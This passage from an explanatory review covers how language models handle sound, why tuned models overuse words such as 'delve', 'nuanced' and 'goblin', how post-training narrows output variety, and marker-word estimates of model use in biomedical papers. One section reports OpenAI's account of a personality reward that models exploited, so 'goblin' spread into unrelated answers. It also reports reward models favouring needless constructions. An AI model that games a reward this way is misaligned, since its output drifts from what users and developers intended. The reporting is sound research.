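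Puns gave a similar result. GPT-4o found the word with the double meaning in 97.6% of sentences but named the word that the pun plays on in only 71.2%. Finding the first word mainly requires understanding meaning, while naming the second also requires knowing how words sound.

Yue and colleagues conclude that models compare sounds using an explicit pronunciation, whereas people do it intuitively. But Pinyin is a form of writing, so a model that uses it is still working with text. The human scores are only a rough guide because they come from three students who each answered a small sample of the questions.

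This result also matters for Toro's experiment, because a reasoning model could break two nonwords into letters or sounds and compare them step by step. Its judgement might then match a person's, or differ from GPT-4o's, for reasons unrelated to a consonant bias.

### Sound symbolism

Sound symbolism is a more direct test of whether models share human intuitions about sound. In the best-known experiment, people match the invented words "bouba" and "kiki" to a rounded shape and a spiky one. Most choose the rounded shape for "bouba", but the strength of the effect varies by language. In data from 25 languages, English speakers made the expected choice for each word 88% of the time, while Mandarin speakers were close to chance.

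In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested four models that accept both text and audio. The test used 2,930 invented words and 8,052 words from English, French, Japanese and Korean that imitate sounds or sensations, such as "boom". The models received each word in ordinary spelling, in the phonetic alphabet or as synthetic speech, and chose between opposites such as "sharp" and "round" or "fast" and "slow".

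The models' average macro F1 was above 0.50, the score expected from guessing, for 16 of 19 pairs of opposites with real words and for 13 of 19 with invented words. A model that always gave the same answer would score below 0.50, so that can't explain these results. But guessing would put about half of the pairs above 0.50, so 13 of 19 is only moderate evidence.

The invented words are a better test than the real words because their correct answers come from human ratings of speech sounds. For the real words, four language models generated the correct answers from dictionary definitions, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also tested. A model could also answer correctly for a real word such as "boom" by using its meaning rather than its sound.

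Jeong and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how strongly one token influences another, in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They measured how much of the attention between each sound and a pair of opposites went to the correct one. For invented words, the share was 52.3% in phonetic spelling and 50.6% in audio, where 50% means no preference. Some sounds matched human associations, such as /k/ with "sharp" and /m/ with "round". But the average effect is tiny, and they included only questions the model had answered correctly.

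### Models that process speech

If text-only models lack direct access to sound, models that process recordings might have more human-like intuitions. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, found little sign of this in eight speech models. The models were given recordings of a woman saying 536 nonwords and rated how rounded and how pointed each one sounded. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings. Based on how well two halves of the human raters agreed, Tsai and colleagues estimated that a model could be expected to reach at most 0.84. Three models showed no significant correlation.

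The models also relied on different properties of the recordings than people did. Human ratings depended most on spectral tilt, which is how quickly a sound's energy decreases from low to high frequencies. The correlation with spectral tilt was 0.43 for people and at most 0.06 for the models.

The famous pair "bouba" and "kiki" gave misleadingly good results. GPT-Audio-1.5 labelled "bouba" as rounded and "kiki" as pointed every time in most of the ten languages analysed, but its answers for the 536 less familiar nonwords had a correlation of only 0.23 with human ratings. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched both words to the right shapes every time, but its correlation for the less familiar nonwords was only 0.39. Both models have probably learned about the experiment from text.

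Tsai and colleagues also show how a two-choice task can go wrong:

- MiniCPM-o-4.5 called "bouba" rounded 90% of the time but also called "kiki" rounded 84% of the time.
- Qwen3-Omni answered "rounded" 89% of the time when that option came first and 45% when it came second.
- Gemma4-E4B always chose whichever shape came first.

Toro's results do not have this last problem, because the consonant change came first in half of the trials. A model that always chose the first option would have scored 50%, not 76%.

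When four of the models rated pictures of shapes without sound, their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.94 to 0.97. These models could tell rounded shapes from pointed ones but mostly failed to connect the shapes with the sounds.

Audio may help more with other tasks. Yue and colleagues turned some of their Chinese questions into synthetic speech and asked models which of four words sounded most like another. Audio models did better than comparable text models. Yet one of them, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, often transcribed the recordings and compared the pinyin, so even a model that receives sound may judge it as text.

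### Rhymes and invented words

Writing a rhyme requires a model to use knowledge of sound while it produces text. Yue and colleagues gave models a line from a Chinese song and asked for a sentence that rhymed with it in either the last syllable or the last two. They rejected answers that copied the original ending.

| Model | One syllable | Two syllables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 8.3% |
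| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 83.0% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97.0% | 84.8% |

A single rhyme is much easier, perhaps because a model can pick a suitable final character from memory. Two rhyming syllables leave far fewer options, and without reasoning the models nearly always failed. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes treated "qù" and "gǔ" as a rhyme. Pinyin writes both with a "u", but the vowels are different, so this error comes from the notation. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and Qwen3 scores improved with model size and reasoning, so newer models may do considerably better.

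*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) studies how a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, rhymes in English. It uses activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal values with values from a different input to see whether the output changes. Unlike a probe, this can show that a component affects the output. The paper identifies a single attention head (a part of the network that moves information between tokens) that promotes information about sound in rhyming tasks. It also finds that the model arranges vowels in a consistent pattern, but that this pattern differs from how the human mouth forms them. The paper cites earlier work at Anthropic that found signs of Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes in advance.

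Sound also matters in invented words. In the last of Vitevitch's tasks, GPT-4o made up words for ten concepts. Most joined parts of existing words, such as "rousrage" for anger at being woken and "stumblop" for tripping over one's own feet. "Cabbinet", for a container that restrains cabbages, is a pun that depends on sound as well as spelling. Three of the ten words had already appeared in books. Ten words are too few to show whether GPT-4o prefers particular sounds, and people did not do the same task.

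### Consonants in essays

Generated text could favor particular sounds in ordinary prose, just as it could favor particular words. Georgiou measured this in *Differentiating Between Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts Using Automatically Extracted Linguistic Features*, which compares five model essays by English teachers with five essays that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics in 2024. A program inferred the sounds from the spelling.

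GPT-4's essays had higher shares of nasal consonants (such as /m/ and /n/), alveolar consonants (such as /t/, /s/ and /n/) and voiceless consonants (such as /p/ and /t/). The teachers' essays had more dental consonants (the "th" sounds) and labiodental ones (/f/ and /v/). The difference in alveolar consonants was the most consistent, since every GPT-4 essay had a higher share of them than every human one.

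Even that difference is weak evidence with so few texts. Its p-value, 0.012, is the lowest that this version of the test can give for two groups of five. Georgiou tested 13 features of sound. Multiplying the p-value by 13 to correct for the number of tests gives 0.16, so none of the differences would remain significant.

If the differences are real, they probably come from grammar. The teachers used more pronouns, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, and many of these contain dental or labiodental consonants, such as "they", "this", "of", "for" and "have". GPT-4 used more nouns, and the common noun endings "-ment" and "-tion" contain nasal and alveolar consonants. Georgiou suggests that the algorithms behind GPT-4 might prioritise certain sounds. Researchers could test the grammatical explanation by comparing the sounds within one word class, such as nouns, in a much larger set of essays. If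 the differences disappeared, the choice of sounds would only be a by-product of GPT-4's noun-heavy style.

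## How training produces overused words

GPT-4o's noun-heavy style and frequent use of words such as "tapestry" must come from some part of its training. Reinhart and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned Llama models suggests that such features arise after pretraining, but this later training has several steps, and developers rarely publish the details. Researchers therefore compare versions of open models, imitate parts of the training process or search the few public training sets. OpenAI has traced one habit using its own records.

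### Five possible causes

| Cause | How it could make a word more common | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The word is already common in the pretraining data | The base model overuses it too |
| Instruction data | The sample answers contain it more often than ordinary text does | It becomes more common after instruction tuning |
| Preference ratings | People choose answers that contain it slightly more often | Raters prefer texts with the word to similar texts without it |
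| Reward models | A program that scores answers gives extra credit for it | An answer's score rises when the word is present |
| Reused output | Developers train on model-written answers that contain it | It appears in that data and becomes more common in the next model |

Several causes can contribute to the overuse of the same word. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) also lists the model's architecture, its tokeniser and the request for scientific prose. The request would be only a partial explanation, because something must already have linked scientific prose with "delve".

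### The training text

Juzek and Ward began with 21 words, including "delves" and "intricate", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused in scientific abstracts and that had also become more common in published ones. The words were far more common in ChatGPT's output than in the scientific abstracts, news texts and Wikipedia pages that the researchers checked. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the comparison is indirect evidence that the training text did not cause the overuse.

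A popular theory was that "delve" came from the English spoken by the people who rate models' answers, for instance in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 overused words in the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, and found no variety in which they were especially common. But most sections of the corpus have only about a million words, too few to count rare words reliably.

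They also measured how predictable abstracts were for the base and chat versions of Llama 2. For the base version, the entropy per word was 1.62 for human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. For the chat version, it was 1.05 for human abstracts and 0.89 for ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's were easier to predict. The two versions share an architecture, so architecture can't explain the change. However, something other than the 21 words could have made ChatGPT's abstracts easier to predict.

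Other evidence points to the later stages of training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that the use of em dashes differs sharply between companies' models, although much of their pretraining text is probably similar. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer models have dropped "delve" and "intricate". If they had copied the web, they would have used both words more, because web text now contains more of them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) summarises a study by Juzek of GPT-4.1 in 34 languages. The model overused a verb meaning "emphasise" in 24 of them. News and web pages in 24 languages are unlikely to share this habit, but tuning data written mostly in English could spread it to all of them.

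### Comparing Llama before and after tuning

Juzek and Ward's second paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), tested preference training more directly. They first looked for words that Llama 3.2 3B Instruct uses more often than Llama 3.2 3B Base.

They took 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and discarded the very short ones, leaving 9,853. They cut each abstract in half and asked both models to continue the first half. GPT-4o then removed comments such as "Certainly, here is" from the continuations. This produced 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from the tuned one. A program labelled every word with its part of speech and dictionary form, and the researchers compared the frequencies.

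| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

A frequency of 0.6 per million means the base model used "nuanced" about once in the whole collection, so the exact percentages are unreliable. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model stayed on that subject. The list as a whole is more reliable. Of the 814 words the tuned model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The list also includes 28 of 32 words that earlier studies named as typical of language models.

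### Imitating the rating process

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. They gave each word a score equal to its percentage increase divided by 1,000, and added up the scores of all the words in a text. "Revolutionize", which rose by 1,160%, adds 1.16 points, while "of", which rose by 2%, adds 0.002.

They then needed pairs of abstracts with the same content and different scores. GPT-4o reduced 50 real abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 abstracts of about 100 words from each set of keywords. The researchers removed every version that contained one of the 21 best-known AI words, because their earlier rating experiment had suggested that people were wary of "delve". For 30 of the 50 sets, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of similar length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

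Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, because companies often recruit raters there. Each participant saw 20 pairs of abstracts and chose the one they preferred overall in each pair. The researchers excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings.

Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time, which Juzek and Ward report as significantly different from 50% (p < 0.01). They conclude that learning from human feedback is at least partly responsible for overused words. They suggest that the preference may reflect ordinary language change between generations, since raters tend to be young and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Alternatively, raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

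Juzek and Ward describe overuse as a kind of misalignment, meaning that a model's output does not fit the values or expectations of a group of people. On this view, a model can match the preferences of its raters and still be misaligned with users who dislike "delve". They leave open whether developers should correct this, since that depends on whose preferences a model ought to reflect.

### What an imitation shows about a laboratory

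The preference is less certain than the paper's p-value suggests. The p-value comes from a test that treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although about 213 people made them. The paper also reports a regression that allows for differences between people and abstracts, but it tests whether the preference differs from 0% rather than 50%. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which means the 52.4% preference does not differ significantly from 50% (p ≈ 0.13).

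Llama's use of "nuanced" rose more than its use of any other word, but participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it did not. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have recognised the word as typical of AI. Meta's raters might have reacted differently if they rated answers before the word had this reputation.

The comparison of the two Llama models also does not isolate the effect of preference training, because Llama Instruct was instruction-tuned too. Juzek and Ward discounted this because nobody had linked instruction tuning to overused words, but later studies have found large changes at that stage.

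Even a firm result would show only that raters like these could have caused the overuse. Meta has not published who its raters were or what instructions they followed. The participants earned an average of $15 an hour, while many feedback workers are poorly paid and under time pressure. The high-scoring abstracts may also have differed from the others in sentence structure or tone. To establish the cause, a laboratory would have to train the same model twice, once with the favoured words in the preferred answers and once without them.

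### Reward models and "not X, but Y"

People rarely rate every answer a model produces in training. Developers often train a reward model on human ratings and use it to score the rest, so any bias in its scores affects a very large number of answers.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a bias in a Mandarin construction meaning "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did in the same amount of text. In 52.8% of the 307 cases examined, the construction was correct but unnecessary, often because nobody had suggested X. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was not just a matter of finally winning, though no one had claimed it was.

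The researchers rewrote each sentence as "Y, not X" and had five reward models score both versions. Where the construction was unnecessary and the scores were not tied, three of the models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of cases. A fourth favoured the original less strongly, and the fifth favoured the rewrite. Two language models used as judges also preferred to keep unnecessary uses, Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly and GPT-6.1-sol only slightly. One judge described the Messi sentence as "slightly odd logically" but still chose it.

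Public training data fits this account. In two collections of preference data, the chosen answers were 15% and 27% more likely to contain the construction than the rejected ones. All five families of open models used it more often after instruction tuning, and the two families that could be checked used it more often still after preference training. But 10 of the 12 open models still used it less often than people did. The public data therefore explains the direction of the change but not its size in commercial models, whose training data is secret. Peng and colleagues also note that their evidence on training is observational.

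### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually direct account of how a word spread, because the company could examine its own rewards and training data.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

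The numbers rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the words concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

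The prompt explained part of this, but not why the number kept growing. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI does not say how much higher the scores were.

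OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so a change to its weights that makes "goblin" more probable in one context can make it more probable in others.

Reused output could then strengthen the habit, in a loop that OpenAI describes in five steps:

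1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the same unusual word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual name for instruction tuning on sample answers.
5. The model learns the word from these examples and produces it even more readily.

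OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less frequent in GPT-5.4 Thinking's output. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the words appeared more often in its output than in GPT-5.4's, although it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress the words.

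Tests of accuracy would not have caught this habit, because an explanation of a programming error is just as correct if it calls the error a little goblin. A general measure of vocabulary would probably have missed it too, since a single rare word hardly changes the type-token ratio of a long text. OpenAI found the habit because someone thought to count that word, and the company has since built new tools for auditing model behaviour.

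This is stronger evidence than an imitation of the rating process because it concerns the actual reward and data. But it is OpenAI's own account, and the company does not report training a model without the Nerdy reward for comparison. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training data for a controlled version of the experiment. The researchers gave the small model Qwen3-4B a prompt based on the Nerdy one, told it to include a goblin in every answer, and kept the answers that complied as training examples.

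### Small amounts of data with large effects

A model can also overuse a word that appears in only a small part of its tuning data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from different developers write 20,000 stories in response to prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and just over half the stories had a lighthouse.

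The developers of OLMo 3, one of the four models, have published its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it:

| Text | "Elias", per million words | "Lighthouse", per million words |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written stories | 2,428 | 3,005 |
| Published novels, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Stories in the later training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |

Of the 78,958 stories used to train OLMo 3 after pretraining, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, but it remained far below the share in the finished stories.

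Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both frequent in the other stories, and that the lighthouse stories are the safe ones left over. They did not test this. They also counted mentions of lighthouses only in the chosen answers of the preference data. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, the preferences themselves would not have favoured lighthouses.

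Supervised fine-tuning can give a model a favourite word before any preference training. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". It also tested OLMo 3.1 32B 200 times at each stage of training. The base model never answered "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, and later stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples.

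### Why a taste for typical text reduces variety

Besides making a model favour particular words, training after pretraining often makes its answers more alike, which researchers call mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this to typicality bias in the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, preference training will favour conventional answers even when others are just as good.

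Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards good answers but penalises a model for moving too far from a reference model, such as the base model. In theory, the best balance is

π*(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y in the reference model, π*(y) is its probability after training, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues split the reward into real quality q and a bonus for typical text:

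r(y) = q(y) + α log π(y)

Putting the second equation into the first gives

π*(y) ∝ π(y)^γ × exp(q(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With γ at 2, the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With γ at 5, they become 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, and the model nearly always tells the same joke. This is like lowering the temperature, except that the effect is built into the weights.

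To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer was also rated more helpful. They obtained 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, where 0 would mean no bias.

This account explains the loss of variety better than the overuse of "nuanced" or "Elias". A bonus for typical text should make rare words rarer, yet these words were rare before tuning and common afterwards. Ratings or sample answers must have favoured them for some other reason. The first equation shows that a slight preference could be enough. In the usual model of preferences, choosing one text 52.4% of the time, as Juzek and Ward's participants did, corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.1. Training would then multiply the odds of the preferred text by 2.6 if β is 0.1, and by about 120 if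 β is 0.02.

### Which stage removes the variety

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, which lets researchers see which stages reduce variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3 7B that went through the same stages with different data. The table shows their results alongside those of two other studies. In the rows from Parikh's study, a higher figure means less variety.

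| Study and model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After preference training | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Tülu 3 70B | Variety of poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% | – |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think | Variety kept | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Instruct | Variety kept | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Parikh, OLMo 3.1 32B | Answers that match the most common one | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
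| Parikh, Tülu 3 8B | Answers that match the most common one | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In every row, supervised fine-tuning causes the largest change, even in the study that attributes the problem to preference ratings. Part of the drop in variety is artificial, because a base model often fails to answer the question and its irrelevant text counts as variety. Parikh found that base models already ranked the most common answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, so fine-tuning may mostly narrow a model's output to answers that were already likely.

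Preference training still reduces variety in some cases. It halved the remaining variety in Tülu's poems and removed much of it in Olmo 3 Instruct. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute such differences to the data. The Think version learned from answers by only two other models and lost most of its variety at once. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think version, learned from more sources and regained some variety, but preference training then removed it. A third version, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of its variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are too varied, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to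 the target whether a model starts with too much or too little.

Some loss of variety is desirable, because wrong answers add variety too. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, only 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

The stories lost variety in meaning, not in wording, which is the most important objection to a simple account based on vocabulary. Across stories written from the same prompt, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the Think version, while a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model's low score for wording may be partly due to the temperature of 0.6, since base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures. Even so, the result fits the high diversity scores of newer models within single texts. A judge also preferred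 the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a test of quality would have shown an improvement even as the plots became more alike.

Changing the prompt can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each. With this prompt, variety in Tülu's poems stayed at about 30% after every training stage, compared with 10.8% after preference training for an ordinary request for a single answer. Human raters found a large difference for jokes and a smaller one for poems and stories. Asking for something unusual works less well. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan".

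### Training on model-written text

Sun and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT dialogues showed that a model trained on another model's output can pick up its whole style, not just single words. Repeating such training over several generations may also remove rare words and ideas. A model underuses some rare items by chance, the next model is trained on fewer examples of them and uses them even less, and eventually they disappear. Earlier experiments that Parikh cites found that rare items disappear first.

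Whether this happens depends on how developers handle the data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated it with numbers instead of language. In one simulation, data with many extreme values began with a spread of about 2.0. The spread hardly changed when each generation added all its output to the existing data. It fell to about 0.24 when a filter selected which output to add, and almost to zero when the selected output replaced the old data. In a second simulation, selection and replacement together eliminated a rare group of values, except in the largest samples, where almost none of the group remained.

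Language is far more complicated than these simulations, but developers do select model-written answers, often with a reward model. This selection can make a few rare words more common because the reward happens to favour them, as with "goblin", and can remove others.

Low variety in model-written data can also make models trained on it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems each and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests before training and 30.6% after training on problems from ordinary prompts. They averaged 37.5% after training on problems from the most effective version of a prompt that asks for several answers and their probabilities.

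## Word frequencies in published writing and speech

The word "delves" is weak evidence about who wrote a particular paper, because some researchers used it long before chatbots existed. Its frequency across a million papers is much more informative. If the share of papers containing it hardly changed for years and then multiplied soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models probably helped write many of the later papers. Researchers call such words marker words. Counting them describes a collection as a whole and can't identify which papers were written with a model's help, so it avoids wrongly accusing individual authors, as AI detectors sometimes do.

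### The excess-vocabulary method

Statisticians measured the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic partly by excess mortality, the number of deaths in a year minus the number expected from earlier years. The method works without knowing what each person died of. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word at least once. A straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022 gave the share expected in 2024. They then compared the two in two ways:

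gap = observed share − expected share

ratio = observed share / expected share

The ratio is better at finding rare words, such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores", which appeared in 13.8 times as many. The gap is better for common words, such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

Vocabulary always changes, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. "Zika" reached 40 times its expected share in 2017, but no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point until the pandemic. The number of words with unusual increases reached 190 in 2021 and 454 in 2024. Nearly all the words from the pandemic years related to a subject, like "respiratory", while most of those from 2024 were style words, like "notably". A new research topic would mainly bring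 new nouns, but of the 379 style words in the 2024 list, 66% were verbs and 14% were adjectives.

Each gap gives a lower bound on model use. If "potential" would otherwise have followed its earlier trend, models must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding that word. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rare style words had a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", had a gap of 13.4 points. The average of 13.5% corresponds to at least 200,000 papers a year.

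This figure is from the published version. The preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), used abstracts up to June 2024, reported a lower bound of about 11%, and listed 319 style words.

The bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computational papers from China. Kobak and colleagues warn that these differences may not reflect actual use, because native speakers could use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words. The researchers suspect that the true share across biomedicine is closer to the highest bounds than to the average.

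### From a lower bound to an estimate

Two of the same researchers later developed a method to estimate the true share. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, start from the fact that a collection mixes papers written with and without model help:

q = (1 − b) × p_human + b × p_LLM

Here q is the share of all papers that contain a marker word, b is the share written with model help, and p_human and p_LLM are the shares containing the word among papers written without and with that help. Solving for b gives

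b = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Researchers can count q and extrapolate p_human from the years before ChatGPT. They can't observe p_LLM, but it can't be more than 1. Replacing it with 1 makes the denominator as large as possible, and therefore gives the smallest possible b:

b ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, 17 points more than the 33% expected from the earlier trend. A model can add "these" only to abstracts that would otherwise lack it, which would be 67% of the total. Dividing 0.17 by 0.67 gives 0.25, so at least 25% of the abstracts were written with a model's help.

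A set of words can give a higher bound, because a model-edited paper is more likely to contain at least one word from a long list than any particular word. This brings p_LLM closer to 1. But if the list is too long, nearly every paper written without a model also contains one of its words, so a small error in p_human greatly changes the result. Holzwarth and colleagues sorted the 379 marker words by frequency and tried sets containing all the words below various thresholds. They discarded sets with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and chose the one with the highest bound. Since nearly all papers contained a word from the best sets, they treat this bound as an estimate of b.

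The researchers applied the method to 1,194,287 papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central (PMC), a free archive of full biomedical articles. A marker word is more likely to appear in a longer section, so they also tested random passages of 255 words.

| Part of the paper | Whole part, 2024 | Whole part, December 2025 | 255-word passage, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 31% | 68% | 67% |
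| Introduction | 34% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 29% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 30% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 43% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 52% | 89% | 40% |

The 89% estimate includes every paper in which a model wrote or edited any part, even a single paragraph. For a random passage from a full paper, the estimate is 40%.

Estimates for 2025 ranged from 85% in South Korea and 82% in China to 39% in the United States and 28% in the United Kingdom. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for all others. Before chatbots, papers from the other countries used fewer of the marker words, many of which are uncommon words. In 2022, 79% of their papers contained at least one word from a fixed set, compared with 92% in the English-speaking group. By 2025 the shares had almost converged, at 95% and 96%.

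### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100,000 documents a year and 500 marker words. The method's estimate was always within two percentage points of the share of documents they had assigned to models. But the simulation treated the word frequencies in human writing as known, so it tests the formula and the choice of words, not whether a line fitted to 2018–2022 correctly predicts how people would have written in December 2025.

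Rewriting the formula makes it easier to see how much an error in that prediction matters:

1 − b = (1 − q) / (1 − p_human)

The right-hand side is the observed share of papers with no marker word divided by the expected share. An estimate of 89% means that papers with no marker word are 11% as common as the trend predicts. If changes in people's own writing habits had halved the expected share, the estimate would still be 78%.

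The lower estimates are much more sensitive to changes in how people write. In the English-speaking countries, the reported estimate of 37% implies that about 6% of papers in 2025 should have had no word from the set, and about 4% did. A change in people's own writing that lowered this share by two percentage points could account for the entire 37%.

Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing. This independent figure is close to the estimate of 77% for full papers from all of 2025, although the survey had only a few hundred respondents and included people outside academia.

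### Rival estimates

Another approach is to measure p_LLM directly by having a model write or revise papers. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a method of this type to 1.12 million papers and preprints. The result depends on the model and prompt. For "these", b would be 36% if the word appeared in 80% of model-edited abstracts, but 63% if it appeared in 60%. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a real case, abstracts of computer science preprints from early 2024, for which Liang and colleagues had estimated 18% in earlier work and Geng and Trotta estimated 35%.

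Kousha and Thelwall, in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers?* (2025), used the frequency of single words to estimate LLM influence. Forms of "underscore" appeared in 4% of PMC papers in 2022 and 20% in 2024, which suggests that LLMs had influenced at least 16% of the 2024 papers.

In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), Siler scored 7.3 million articles from four publishers on how often they used 228 words that had become much more common after 2022. The estimated share of articles influenced by language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. The table compares all these methods for 2024.

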